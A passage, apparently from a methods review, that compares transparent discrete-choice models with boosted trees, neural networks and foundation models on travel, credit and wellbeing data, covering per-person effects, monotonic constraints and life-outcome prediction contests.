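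The problem also depends on how many trips are recorded per person. When the researchers kept only two training trips per person, the mixed logit was slightly ahead for new people, but with five or more it was behind. They then fitted the mixed logit to the full data as if each trip came from a different person. Its average probability for new people rose to 78.1%, and its log-loss was 0.424, compared with 0.440 for the multinomial logit and 0.450 for the mixed logit fitted in the usual way. Allowing for unrecorded differences between people can therefore slightly improve predictions even for new people, if the model is fitted for that purpose.

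In their second dataset, a survey about Covid vaccines, 2,147 British respondents each answered six questions. For new respondents, the mixed model's log-loss was 1.284, only slightly better than the 1.301 of a nested logit with the same weights for everyone. For the sixth question, using a respondent's five earlier answers reduced the mixed model's log-loss from 1.315 to 1.080.

That last question described long waits for free vaccines and high fees for paid ones, a combination outside the range of the other questions. The nested logit predicted that 83% of respondents would choose a free vaccine. The mixed model predicted 72%, the actual share, even without using anyone's earlier answers. This is only one scenario, but it suggests that modelling varied tastes can improve forecasts under new conditions even when it barely improves ordinary test scores.

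Hess and van Cranenburgh's results affect how to read comparisons with black boxes, although they didn't test any, because a mixed logit could predict less accurately than boosted trees for new people but more accurately for people whose past choices are known. A fair test on people with known choices would give both models the same history. The earlier comparison of TabPFN with a hierarchical model on purchase histories came close to this.

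### Boosted trees with a constant for each person

An analyst can give boosted trees a person's history by adding columns, such as the share of earlier trips made by car. The analyst can also add a random effect, a constant for each person that the software estimates alongside the trees and shrinks towards zero when there is little evidence. Suppose a woman's three recorded wages are on average 10% above the trees' predictions. If wages vary as much between women as they do within one woman's record, her estimated constant is 3/(3 + 1) of that 10%, or 7.5%. The constant is zero for a woman with no recorded wages.

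*Gaussian Process Boosting* (2020) tests this combination on a panel of 4,711 young working women in the United States, with 28,534 wage observations. The combination was more accurate than ordinary boosting that treated each woman's identity as one more category. It also beat a linear model with a constant for each woman, so the trees' curves and interactions improved predictions even after both models had allowed for differences between people. The test sets included both women who were in the training data and women who weren't, so the results don't show how much of either gain applies to women the model hasn't seen. *A Comparison of Machine Learning Methods for Data with High-Cardinality Categorical Variables* (2023) likewise found that random effects improved machine learning models on several datasets, and that boosted trees with random effects beat neural networks with random effects.

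Labee, Rasouli and Kim applied the idea to travel in *Predicting mode choice using boosted trees in a multi-level panel effect model*. They used 33,443 trips by 3,443 people in a Dutch panel whose members keep a diary for three days a year. Their method fits boosted trees, then sorts the trips into 100 or 200 clusters by how much each predictor contributed to the prediction. A Bayesian logit then estimates a constant for each cluster and each person, and in some versions for each of a person's travel days.

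| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 80.2% |
| With a constant for each person | 80.6% to 80.9% |
| With constants for each person and travel day | 85.5% to 85.8% |

Labee and colleagues didn't keep each person's trips together when they split the data, so the models were tested on new trips by people who were also in the training set. The average person made only about three trips a day, and when one was in the test set, the others were usually in the training set. The constant for the day may therefore mostly reflect that someone who cycled out also cycled back. The constant for the person added less than a point, perhaps because the plain boosted trees could already identify many travellers from predictors such as the distance from home to the nearest station.

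### Learning tastes from recorded traits

For people without a history, a model has only recorded traits to go on. Choice modellers usually multiply a few traits by a few attributes, for example income by cost. Han, Zegras and colleagues (2020), in *A Neural-embedded Choice Model*, introduced TasteNet-MNL, which hands this job to a neural network. The network takes the traveller's traits *z* and outputs a weight for each attribute, and a logit then uses those weights in an ordinary utility:

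Vᵢ = Σₖ βₖ(z) xᵢₖ.

The network does not take journey times or fares as inputs. Training adjusts it so that the final choice probabilities fit the data, and a function applied to its output can keep the weights for time negative.

The researchers first simulated travellers whose value of time depended on their income, whether they worked full-time and whether their hours were flexible. These traits also interacted, so income mattered more for full-time workers. On 2,000 test choices, a logit that let each trait affect the weight on time separately had a log-loss of 0.546. A logit with all the right interaction terms specified in advance reached 0.460, and TasteNet-MNL reached 0.466 by learning the interactions from the data.

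They also let the first logit's weight on time vary randomly between travellers, as in a mixed logit. This lowered the log-loss only to 0.528. The estimated spread in this weight was statistically significant, although the data included everything that made the simulated travellers differ. An analyst could easily have mistaken the effect of interactions missing from the model for differences in taste missing from the data.

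The real test used SwissMetro, with 10,692 choices by 1,192 people:

| Model | Test log-loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Logit with few trait terms | 0.755 | 66.0% |
| Logit with age, income and trip purpose affecting the weight on time | 0.720 | 67.8% |
| Logit with every trait affecting every weight | 0.698 | 67.8% |
| TasteNet-MNL | 0.645 | 70.3% |

The third logit is TasteNet-MNL without its hidden layer, so the last improvement of 0.053 comes from combinations of traits. But Han and colleagues split the choices at random, and each person made about nine, so most of the test choices came from people who were also in the training data. The traits can form 5,760 combinations, nearly five for every respondent, so the network could partly identify individuals by their traits. Its advantage over the logit might therefore be smaller for new people. The comparison also did not include an unrestricted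 black box.

### Functional effects models

*Functional effects models* (Salvadé and Hillel, 2025) extended the approach to boosted trees. A functional intercept is each option's constant, calculated by a black box from the traveller's traits, and a functional slope is a weight calculated in the same way. TasteNet-MNL has both, whereas FI-RUMBoost has only the functional intercept, which it combines with RUMBoost's readable curves for time, cost and other trip attributes.

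Because these constants depend on traits, the model can compute them for people outside the training data. In a simulation with 2,000 new people, FI-RUMBoost's constants were off by an average of 0.04, compared with 0.11 for a mixed logit that had to use the population average. Log-loss was almost the same, at 1.344 for FI-RUMBoost and 1.349 for the mixed logit. The simulation favoured FI-RUMBoost because the true constants were exact functions of the recorded traits.

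The researchers then compared the models on SwissMetro and the London travel diaries. These are the log-losses on the test data:

| Model | Traveller's traits included | SwissMetro | London |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multinomial logit | No | 0.854 | 0.841 |
| RUMBoost | No | 0.786 | 0.824 |
| Neural network | No | 0.746 | 0.840 |
| Boosted trees | No | 0.622 | 0.805 |
| Network learns intercepts and slopes (as in TasteNet-MNL) | Yes | 0.670 | 0.691 |
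| Boosted trees learn intercepts and slopes | Yes | 0.614 | 0.699 |
| FI-RUMBoost | Yes | 0.630 | 0.673 |

In London, FI-RUMBoost appears to beat the black-box boosted trees by 0.132, but the comparison is uneven because the black box had no access to age, driving licences or the number of cars in the household. The experiment shows that respondents' traits help prediction, but not that a partly readable model uses them better than a black box would.

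The earlier RUMBoost paper contains the fairer test. There, Salvadé and Hillel gave every model the travellers' traits. They trained on the first two years of the London diaries, keeping households together during tuning, and tested on the rest:

| Model, with traits | Log-loss | Distance from boosted trees |
|---|---|---|
| Multinomial logit | 0.709 | 0.055 |
| RUMBoost | 0.674 | 0.020 |
| Neural network | 0.667 | 0.013 |
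| FI-RUMBoost | 0.663 | 0.009 |
| Boosted trees (LightGBM) | 0.654 | |

Given the same information, the black box was again slightly ahead. Replacing the logit's straight lines with curves closed almost two thirds of the gap, and letting traits combine freely in the intercept closed another fifth. The remaining gap of 0.009 is about the difference between FI-RUMBoost's scores in the two papers (0.663 and 0.673), so a change in the setup could affect the score as much as the choice between the two models.

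Together, the papers suggest that differences between respondents widen the gap. The London logit trailed boosted trees by 0.036 without traits and by 0.055 with them. Traits improved the logit by about 0.13 and the trees by about 0.15, so a simple model could use most of the information in them, and the trees gained a little extra from combining them. This estimate is tentative because the boosted trees in the later paper were still improving when they reached the limit of 3,000 rounds, so the gap without traits may be wider than 0.036.

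The SwissMetro results are harder to interpret. Boosted trees without any respondent traits did almost as well as the best model with them. Salvadé and Hillel don't mention keeping each respondent's answers on the same side of the train-test split, so the trees may have linked answers from the same person through similar travel times and costs. Such leakage can't explain every gap on this survey, though, because the random forest also beat the logits when Muñoz and colleagues split the data by person.

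The third dataset came from a European survey of older people, with 281,975 observations of 130,620 respondents. The models predicted how many of 12 depressive symptoms a person had, and the data were split into training and test sets by person. FI-RUMBoost was wrong by an average of 1.37 symptoms and an ordinal logit by 1.42. The logit again wasn't given traits such as age, income and country, so even this small difference overstates what the learned intercept contributed. The six models with functional effects were all within about 0.01 symptoms of each other. Salvadé and Hillel didn't test an unrestricted black box on these data.

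### Is a learned taste function transparent?

For any one traveller, TasteNet-MNL gives an ordinary logit with eight weights and constants. A reader can see how that person trades time against money and work out their value of time by division. The network that produces those numbers is much harder to read. On SwissMetro, it had 80 hidden units and roughly 2,000 weights, compared with 144 coefficients in the largest logit.

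Han and colleagues call a model interpretable if it gives credible answers to "what if" questions about individual travellers. TasteNet-MNL may well meet that definition, but it isn't transparent in the sense used here. The researchers plot how a weight changes with income while the other traits stay fixed, but the traits interact, so the plot can look different for a traveller whose other traits differ.

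FI-RUMBoost keeps more of the model readable, because only the constants come from a black box. Its curves show exactly how much utility a ten-minute saving adds, which is the same for everyone. But the saving's effect on the probability of taking the train also depends on the traveller's constants, and nobody can read the trees that produce those. This matters most for explaining why two people get different predictions for the same trip.

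A mixed logit has no such hidden part. The one fitted to the GPS data had 22 parameters, only eight more than the multinomial logit, and these 22 describe the average and spread of each taste. Calculating one person's prediction requires a computer, but the assumptions behind it can be written on one page.

A model can also give each trait its own curve, as plain RUMBoost does. In London, its log-loss was 0.011 higher than FI-RUMBoost's. Adding a few pairwise terms between traits, such as age and car ownership, might close part of that gap while keeping the whole rule readable, but neither paper tested such a model.

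## Do monotonic constraints cost accuracy?

A monotonic constraint allows a prediction to move in only one direction as a predictor increases. It usually reduces accuracy only slightly when analysts choose the right direction, but far more when they choose the wrong one. With the right direction, boosted trees lost less than 1% of their AUC on average across five credit datasets, and neural networks' log-loss worsened by about 0.01 on the SwissMetro travel survey.

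### Why demand should fall with price

If a railway raises a fare or a journey gets longer, and nothing else changes, fewer people should take the train. A logit follows this rule as long as its weights on cost and time are negative. A model that breaks it may forecast that a higher fare will attract passengers, or that travellers would pay for a longer journey, so planners can't use it to set fares or judge a new line.

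A model can predict choices more accurately than a logit and still get the effect of price wrong. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Foundation Model Predictions in Discrete-Choice Models with Structural Guarantees*, tested two tabular foundation models, TabPFN and Mitra, on 6,362 choices between wearable devices. Both were right about 67% of the time, compared with 63% for a logit. But when the researchers raised a device's price slightly, its predicted probability of being chosen fell on only 41% of the test rows with TabPFN and 46% with Mitra. These errors didn't cancel out in the totals. When the first device became 10% more expensive, TabPFN's forecast of its market share rose by 4.4 percentage points, while the logit's fell by 4.8.

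One cause is noise where data are sparse. A flexible model estimates the effect of each price range mostly from the cases in that range. If 53% of people would buy at one price and 51% at the next price up, a survey with 100 respondents at each price will show more buyers at the higher price about 36% of the time. With 10,000 at each, that happens only 0.2% of the time. Few surveys have many respondents with very expensive tickets or very long journeys, and a model that also splits people by age and income leaves even fewer in each group. A logit is less vulnerable because it estimates a single weight on price from all respondents.

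### When pooling helps and when it harms

The simplest way to impose the rule is to average neighbouring values that are in the wrong order. Here is an invented survey of demand at four prices:

| Price | Observed share | Share with the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| €5 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| €10 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| €15 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| €20 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Demand appears to rise between €10 and €15, so the constraint replaces both shares with their average. If the true shares at those prices are 0.53 and 0.51, the observed shares are each off by 0.03, and their summed squared error is 0.0018. The average is off by only 0.01 at each price, so the error falls to 0.0002.

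Pooling two equally large groups keeps their average and changes only the difference between them. Here, it replaced an observed rise of 0.04 with zero, which is closer to the true fall of 0.02. If true demand is flat or falling, zero is always closer to the truth than an observed rise, so pooling must reduce the error.

Now suppose that demand really does rise between €10 and €15, perhaps because some buyers take the higher price as a sign of better service. If the true shares are 0.51 and 0.55, pooling increases the summed squared error from 0.0002 for the observed shares to 0.0010. More data would not fix this, because the pooled shares would both approach 0.53 as the sample grew, while the observed shares would approach the true values.

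The loss of accuracy can be greater when a predictor has a U-shaped effect. If average life satisfaction were 7.4 at age 25, 7.0 at 45 and 7.4 at 65, a model whose predictions could not rise with age would predict 7.4, 7.2 and 7.2, with no recovery after midlife.

### How boosted trees enforce the rule

Boosted trees can apply monotonic constraints while they learn. According to Salvadé and Hillel, the algorithm rejects any split that puts the values of the two branches in the wrong order, and it limits the values that later splits can produce.

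Suppose that utility must fall as the fare rises, and a tree first splits at €10, giving cheaper trips a value of +0.3 and more expensive ones −0.1. This split is allowed because the cheaper trips have the higher value. The tree then splits the more expensive trips by income and, without the constraint, would give high earners +0.5. A high earner's utility would then rise from 0.3 to 0.5 as the fare passed €10, even though the first split was allowed. To prevent this, the algorithm uses the midpoint of the first two values, 0.1, as a ceiling for all later values on the expensive side and a floor for those on the cheap side, so the high earners get at most 0.1.

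Each tree's output then falls or stays flat as the fare increases, whatever the traveller's other characteristics, and so does the sum of the outputs. The rule therefore holds at every fare, including those that nobody in the survey paid.

An analyst can make an EBM monotonic after training by pooling values in its shape functions, which are lookup tables. According to Salvadé and Hillel, EBM software in early 2024 offered monotonicity only in this way, and only for predictors without interaction terms.

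### How neural networks enforce it

If all the weights between an input and a network's output are positive and each nonlinear step is increasing, the output can only rise with the input. Reversing the sign of the input makes the output fall instead. This method guarantees monotonicity, but it can restrict the network severely. In tests by Wang and colleagues, a network of this kind predicted 52.6% of London trips correctly, compared with 70.8% for a logit. The logit's predictions were also monotonic in cost, so monotonicity itself can't explain the difference. TasteNet-MNL restricts the signs of the taste weights that its network produces. This also guarantees monotonicity, and the model predicted 72.4% of the same trips correctly.

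A lattice network stores a value at each point of a grid and interpolates between them. If the values are in the right order along the price axis, the prediction is monotonic in price everywhere. But the grid can become large. Ten predictors need 1,024 values even with only two grid points per predictor. Haj-Yahia, Mansour and Toledo also warn in *Incorporating domain knowledge in deep neural networks for discrete choice models* (2025) that such a rigid structure may oversimplify behaviour.

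They propose a penalty instead, which works with any network. For an option's own price, training minimises

−log-likelihood + λ × Σ max(0, ∂P/∂price).

The derivative is the change in the option's predicted probability as its price rises. The researchers measure it by raising the price a little and comparing the predictions before and after. The penalty is zero if the derivative is negative, as it should be, and grows with the size of the violation if it is positive. λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to fit.

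Penalty-based training checks for effects in the wrong direction at artificial data points spread evenly over the range of prices and times. These points need no recorded choice because the penalty concerns only the direction of the effect, so they can cover regions where the survey has few respondents. The penalty discourages violations but can't guarantee that none remain, especially between or beyond these points.

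Other researchers have developed similar penalties. *Deep neural networks for choice analysis* (Feng, Yao and colleagues, 2024) regularises the gradients of choice networks, and *DIM* (2025) measures violations against a linear baseline without changing the network's architecture.

Foundation models pose a harder problem, because users normally don't retrain them. Wang and colleagues therefore fit a logit with negative weights on cost and time, freeze those weights, and add a small correction based on the foundation model's predictions. On SwissMetro respondents who weren't in the training data, the logit was 64.8% accurate, the foundation model TabPFN 72.5% and the combination 71.6%. The combined model isn't transparent, and its guarantee that a higher price won't raise predicted demand holds only if the foundation model's original prediction stays fixed when the price changes. When the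 researchers let another foundation model, Mitra, update its prediction for the new price in the London data, the combined model forecast more driving at a higher driving cost in eight of ten refits.

### The cost of the constraint alone

To measure the cost of monotonicity, an analyst has to train the same model twice and change nothing but the constraint. Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, did this with XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost on five credit datasets. Both versions of each model had the same training rows, predictors and tuning grid. The table gives the average loss over the three programs. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so an increase is a loss:

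| Dataset | Training rows | Constrained predictors | Fall in AUC | Rise in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 700 | 4 of 20 | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| Polish bankruptcies | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.4% | 12.9% |
| Taiwanese credit cards | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Lending Club | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% | 0.0% |

On the two largest datasets, the constraint barely reduced accuracy. The German results ranged from a loss of 1.1% to a gain of 0.5%, depending on the program. With only 300 test cases, none of them differed reliably from zero.

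The Polish companies are the exception. Koklev suggests that constraining 41 financial ratios at once removed too much flexibility for a dataset of that size. Some of the directions may also have been wrong. When Koklev reversed every constraint in XGBoost, the loss of AUC on the Polish data was only 1.6 times as large as with the supposedly correct directions. On Give Me Some Credit, it was about 100 times as large, at 21.2%. Reversing the directions made so little difference on the Polish data that many of the ratios probably have no clear direction.

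The average loss from reversed constraints was 8.6%, compared with 0.9% for correct ones. Koklev therefore advises constraining only predictors whose direction is well established, and leaving others, such as age, free unless the data support a constraint. Survey researchers should probably be even more cautious, because few attitudes have as obvious an effect on behaviour as debt has on default.

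The experiment by Haj-Yahia and colleagues is closer to survey practice. They used 7,778 SwissMetro choices and trained two kinds of network, each with and without the penalty. In one, the attributes of every option could affect every option's score. In the other, each option's utility depended only on its own attributes and the traveller's characteristics. This design separates the two restrictions. These are the log-losses on the test data:

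| Network | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| All attributes affect every option | 0.679 | 0.688 |
| Only an option's own attributes affect its utility | 0.686 | 0.694 |

The monotonicity penalty raised log-loss by 0.009 in the first network and 0.008 in the second. Restricting the network to an option's own attributes raised it by 0.007 without the penalty and 0.006 with it. Together they raised it by 0.015, so neither restriction made the other's effect much larger. The logit's log-loss was 0.762, so even the network with both restrictions kept more than four fifths of the unrestricted network's advantage over the logit. However, the logit had no interaction terms, and a fuller one would have had a log-loss closer to the networks'.

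The test set held only about 1,560 choices, so differences of 0.009 could easily be due to chance. With the penalty, accuracy rose from 70.0% to 71.4% in the first network and stayed at 70.8% in the second. The penalty also slightly reduced the error in predicted market shares.

The constrained networks had slightly worse log-loss on the test data than the unconstrained ones. Haj-Yahia and colleagues argue that the constrained networks generalise better, because their scores dropped less between the training and test data. But the drop was smaller mainly because these networks fitted the training data less closely.

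The monotonicity penalty reduced violations but did not eliminate them. The researchers varied each travel time and cost from 50% to 150% of its current level. In the first network, raising the fare of the proposed high-speed system increased its predicted probability in 20.6% of checks without the penalty and 1.2% with it. In the second network, the penalty reduced this figure from 8.1% to zero, but a longer drive still made driving more likely in 0.2% of checks.

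The effect on accuracy also depends on the strength of the penalty, λ. In simulations with known tastes, raising λ to about 100 removed nearly all the negative values of time without noticeably harming the fit. Much larger values of λ made predictions sharply worse, because the penalty for rare violations then outweighed the fit to the choices during training.

### Searching for models with fewer non-monotonic predictors

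An analyst may not know in advance which predictors to constrain. Schneider and colleagues use a search algorithm to choose them. It finds boosted-tree models that predict well while using few predictors, few interactions and few predictors whose effects can change direction. These aims conflict, so the search produces a set of models, none of which is better than another on every aim.

Their algorithm first guesses each predictor's direction by fitting small decision trees to samples of the data and checking whether the trees' predictions mostly rise or fall as the predictor increases. It then creates new candidates by combining and altering the best models found so far. Predictors that may interact form a group, and the whole group is either constrained or free.

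The researchers count a predictor as monotonic only if the software enforced monotonicity. Testing a finished model would be unreliable because a violation could occur at an untested combination of values.

On 20 datasets with yes/no outcomes, the most accurate models from the search had a similar AUC to tuned XGBoost but used fewer predictors, interactions and non-monotonic effects. In 40% of runs, the search found a model that was at least as good as tuned XGBoost on all four measures and better on at least one. Part of this advantage comes from the counting rule, which counts every predictor in an ordinary XGBoost model as non-monotonic even if its effect goes only one way. The search changed several things at once, so it shows that accurate models can have many constraints, but not how each constraint affected accuracy.

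### RUMBoost

RUMBoost combines monotonic constraints with the structure of a choice model. It starts from a logit's list of utilities and replaces each weight with a sum of trees:

Vᵢ = cᵢ + Σₖ fᵢₖ(xᵢₖ).

Here cᵢ is the constant for option *i*, and fᵢₖ is the curve that the trees build for attribute *k*. In each round, the algorithm turns the current utilities into choice probabilities with the logit formula, calculates how each utility should change to reduce the log-loss, and adds one small tree per option. Each tree can split on only one attribute, whichever reduces the loss most. Adding up an option's trees for one attribute gives fᵢₖ, a stepped curve that anyone can plot. For London, Salvadé and Hillel ran 1,300 rounds with four modes of travel.

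The trees for an option's utility can use that option's own attributes and the traveller's characteristics, but not the attributes of other options. Without this restriction, a monotonic utility wouldn't guarantee that demand for an option falls when its price rises. A higher train fare could lower the train's utility a little and the car's utility a lot, which would raise the probability of choosing the train.

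The researchers required utility to fall as travel time, cost and distance increased, and the utility of driving to rise with car ownership and possession of a driving licence. They left age and departure time unconstrained because theory gives no expected direction for their effects.

The last step replaces the stepped curves for trip attributes with smooth ones made of cubic pieces. The software tests between three and eight joining points for each curve, minimising a score that penalises both poor fit and extra pieces. The joining method keeps each curve monotonic. The smooth curves have a usable slope everywhere, so they avoid the undefined values of time that ordinary trees produce.

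On the London data, RUMBoost's log-loss was 0.674, which was 0.035 better than the logit's, close to those of two neural networks, and 0.020 worse than LightGBM's. Smoothing barely changed RUMBoost's log-loss, bringing it to 0.673. The black boxes were tuned over 1,000 trials each, whereas RUMBoost used mostly default settings.

Monotonic constraints probably account for less than 0.01 of the 0.020 gap between RUMBoost and LightGBM. Salvadé and Hillel didn't test a version with only those constraints removed, and RUMBoost also lacks interactions and access to rival options' attributes. But FI-RUMBoost (first called FE-RUMBoost), which lets travellers' characteristics interact and keeps the constraints on trip attributes, came within 0.009 of LightGBM. Those interactions, along with some extra tuning, therefore account for about half the gap. The remaining 0.009 includes the effects of monotonicity,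 the exclusion of rivals' attributes, and any missing interactions between a traveller's characteristics and the trip.

Even the logit needed constraints on these data. Its weight on the fuel cost of driving was exactly zero, the highest value allowed, which suggests that the best-fitting weight would have been positive. A logit without the limit would then have predicted more driving when fuel became more expensive. RUMBoost's curve for the cost of driving instead drops steeply at first, levels off, and drops again at around £2, a shape that a straight line can't reproduce.

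### Turning RUMBoost into an ordinary logit

Salvadé and Hillel (2025), in *Assisted specification of discrete choice models with piece-wise linear utility functions*, use boosting only to find where the curves bend. The trees produce slopes instead of utility values, so each curve is made of connected straight lines. Keeping every slope at or below zero guarantees that utility never rises with time or cost. Salvadé and Hillel then put the same bends into a logit and estimate its weights in the usual way, with standard errors and significance tests.

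The method was applied to 9,036 SwissMetro choices by 1,004 people. For the high-speed system, the curve bends at a journey time of 91 minutes, and an extra minute after that point matters about a third as much as one before it. The new logit has 30 free parameters, 12 more than the version with straight lines, and a person can still read all of them.

The new model's log-likelihood was −6,816, compared with −6,869 for the simpler logit. The improvement was about 0.006 per choice, and a standard test strongly favoured the new model. But the test overstates the evidence for that model, because the boosting step had already searched the same data for the best places to put the bends. Both log-likelihoods also come from the data used to fit the models, so they don't show whether the bends improve predictions for new choices.

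Four of the slopes ended up at exactly zero. Three of them cover all train fares above 129 francs, so the model treats a ticket for 300 francs as no less attractive than one for 130. This satisfies the constraint, but it can't be right for most travellers. To forecast the effect of expensive tickets, an analyst would have to remove those bends, so that a single slope covers all fares, or set a minimum slope based on other evidence.

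## How large is the gap when surveys are used to predict wellbeing and life events?

With the same survey answers, boosted trees explain between 0.5 and 3.4 percentage points more of the variance in life satisfaction than a linear regression. In two contests to predict life events, the best models also beat simple regressions, narrowly in one and clearly in the other. But the best models had many more predictors than the regressions, so these comparisons aren't like for like.

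### Life satisfaction in three countries

Oparina and colleagues gave the regression and the boosted trees two sets of predictors. The standard set, which resembled those in most wellbeing research, contained age, sex, income, health, marital status, employment, home ownership and nine others. The extended set contained everything in the survey except direct measures of wellbeing and mental health, such as happiness or satisfaction with particular parts of life. It had about 450 variables in the German and British panels and 67 in the American Gallup poll. The German and British samples had roughly 26,000 to 41,000 people a year, and the American ones had 115,000 to 352,000.

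These are the R-squared values on held-out respondents. Some gaps differ by 0.001 from the figures beside them because of rounding:

| Survey | Predictors | Linear regression | Boosted trees | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Standard | 0.103 | 0.133 | 0.029 |
| Germany | All | 0.284 | 0.318 | 0.034 |
| UK | Standard | 0.129 | 0.133 | 0.005 |
| UK | All | 0.215 | 0.243 | 0.028 |
| US | Standard | 0.122 | 0.140 | 0.017 |
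| US | All | 0.270 | 0.280 | 0.010 |

*Human Wellbeing and Machine Learning* (Oparina, Tkatchenko and colleagues, 2022), the preprint of this study, gives the American gap with all variables as 0.018 in a table but 0.010 in the text. The journal version uses 0.010 throughout, which matches the R-squared values.

In all six comparisons, both models had the same predictors and training respondents. With the extended set, the researchers also tried LASSO, a linear regression with a penalty that drops weak predictors. It did marginally better than the plain regression, so the gap between boosted trees and the best linear model was slightly smaller than the table shows.

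Adding more predictors clearly widened the gap only in the British data, although a flexible model should benefit more from them because it can combine them in more ways. The gap barely changed in Germany and shrank in the US, while the extra variables roughly doubled R-squared for both kinds of model.

Among the other black boxes, random forests given all the variables predicted less accurately than the regression in Germany and the US, and neural networks were no better than the regression in preliminary tests.

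Even the largest of the six gaps makes little difference to a typical prediction. If answers on the 0 to 10 scale have a standard deviation of 1.8 points, raising R-squared from 0.284 to 0.318 lowers the typical error (RMSE) from 1.52 points to 1.49.

Oparina and colleagues argue that the gains are still substantial compared with the value of knowing about someone's health. Removing health from the German regression with standard variables lowers R-squared by 0.028, about as much as boosting adds. In the UK, boosting adds only 15% as much as health does. With all the variables, the British figure rises to 156%, but partly because the hundreds of other answers make up for the missing health variables. Removing the health variables then lowers the regression's R-squared by only 0.018, compared with 0.034 in the standard set.

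### Why boosting adds so little

In the preprint, Oparina and colleagues point out that most of the predictors are yes/no answers or categories. The effect of a yes/no predictor can't be curved, because any function of a variable that is either 0 or 1 is a straight line:

f(x) = f(0) + (f(1) − f(0)) × x.

A question with five possible answers works the same way if the regression has a separate yes/no column for each answer, because it can then fit any pattern across the five. Boosted trees can therefore do better only by fitting interactions or curves in the few numeric predictors. The standard regression already included age squared and the logarithm of income, which fit curves for two of the most important numeric predictors.

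The preprint also suggests that curved effects may belong to predictors that matter little, or appear only at extreme values, where there are few respondents. The income results fit that explanation. Over most of the range, the boosted trees' predictions closely followed the regression's logarithmic curve, but predicted satisfaction stopped rising above about €50,000 a year in Germany and £40,000 in the UK, with income adjusted for household size. For age, their predictions showed the familiar U shape, but with a sharp bend at around 65 that a quadratic curve can't reproduce. Oparina and colleagues suspect that the bend reflects retirement.

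An additive model could fit both of these shapes, and a reader could see them in a plot. The study didn't include one, so the gap between boosted trees and the best transparent model may well be smaller than the gap between boosted trees and linear regression.

No model could reach an R-squared of 1 on these data, because people answer the same question differently from one interview to the next. Suppose each answer is the sum of a stable level of satisfaction *s* and random noise *e*, such as a passing mood. The correlation between two answers by the same person is then

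Var(s) / (Var(s) + Var(e)).

This is also the R-squared of a model given the exact value of *s*, so the correlation between repeated answers sets an upper limit on R-squared. Oparina and colleagues use a value of 0.59 from earlier research. If people remember their first answer and repeat it, the true limit is lower.

On the German data, the regression with all variables reached 48% of that ceiling and the boosted trees reached 54%. The trees were still 0.27 below the ceiling, a gap eight times as large as their lead over the regression. Better information about respondents could therefore improve predictions much more than switching from the regression to boosted trees did.

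### Emotions, students and voters

The gap was wider for emotions than for life satisfaction. The Gallup poll asks whether people felt worry, sadness, anger or pain the day before, and whether they smiled or felt happiness or enjoyment. In the preprint, Oparina and colleagues averaged these yes/no answers into a negative and a positive score. Boosting raised R-squared by 0.041 for negative emotions, from 0.423 to 0.464, and by 0.036 for positive ones. The gain for life evaluation in the same poll was at most 0.018, so a small gap for one psychological measure doesn't guarantee a small gap for another, even in the same survey.

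*Identifying the top predictors of student well-being across cultures using machine learning* used LightGBM to predict students' life satisfaction from 37 questionnaire measures. The model explained 33.6% of the variance, and a version with only the top five predictors explained 31.2%. This small difference suggests that a model short enough to read could retain most of the useful information. The study compared LightGBM with other tree ensembles, so these scores don't measure a gap with regression.

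Like-for-like tests on vote choice seem to be rare, so it's unclear how far any of these results apply to political surveys.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

Life events are harder to predict than feelings, at least several years ahead. Researchers on the Fragile Families study have followed thousands of children born in large American cities around 2000, interviewing the children, their parents and their teachers. In a prediction challenge based on the study, 160 teams received 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, covering birth to age nine. For half of the families, they also received six outcomes measured at age 15, which they had to predict for the other half. The outcomes were the child's school grades and grit (perseverance), the household's material hardship and any eviction, and whether the main carer had lost a job or taken part in job training.

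*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* reports a best R-squared of about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for each of the other four outcomes. For a yes/no outcome, if the predicted probabilities are well calibrated, R-squared equals the difference between the average predicted probability for people who experienced the event and the average for everyone else. With an eviction rate of 6%, an R-squared of 0.05 would mean an average predicted risk of about 11% for evicted families and 6% for the rest.

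The benchmark regression used the mother's ethnicity, marital status and education at the child's birth, plus the outcome or a close proxy measured at age nine. It predicted nearly as well as the best entry and better than many of the others.

The winners used more variables and more complex methods than the benchmark, so their lead over it is not a like-for-like gap. But the lead is small, so neither the extra variables nor the complex methods can have helped much, unless one made predictions worse and the other compensated. That is possible because there were about six times as many variables as training families, and a flexible model can easily find coincidental patterns in such data.

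*Winning Models for Grade Point Average, Grit, and Layoff* (2019) describes how one team won on three outcomes by combining two tree-based models, a random forest and boosted trees, with an elastic net, which is a linear model that penalises large weights. The team's predictions were at most 20% better than guessing the average.

The choice of method had little effect on which families the models got wrong. For every outcome, the predictions of the two most different entries were closer to each other than the best entry's predictions were to the truth. Most teams made large errors on the same families, typically those with unusual outcomes, such as very high or low grades. Garip, in *What failure to predict life outcomes can teach us*, asks whether surveys miss something essential about these families, and adds that the dataset may be too limited for machine learning to show its strengths.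 Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 families in depth to look for what the surveys might have missed.

### Predicting births in the Netherlands

A more recent contest, PreFer, addressed the question of limited data. Teams used information up to 2020 to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. *Combining the Strengths of Dutch Survey and Register Data* (2024) explains that the organisers paired a survey with government registers. The LISS panel surveys a small sample on a broad range of topics, including whether they want children. The registers cover the whole population but don't record anyone's intentions.

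*Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. For the survey, 147 researchers in 41 teams submitted 69 valid models. The teams trained them on 987 people with known outcomes, and the organisers tested them on another 395. For the registers, 12 teams submitted 11 models, which were trained on about four million people and tested on more than a million. The organisers kept households together when they split the data.

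The organisers also fitted two logistic regressions as benchmarks. The demographic one used age, gender, partnership status, education, whether the person had children and the age of the youngest. The other had a single predictor with nine categories, based on whether people expected to have a child and how soon. One of the categories was a current pregnancy. The table compares these benchmarks with the winning models:

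| Data | Model | F1 | Precision | Sensitivity | AUC | Log-loss |
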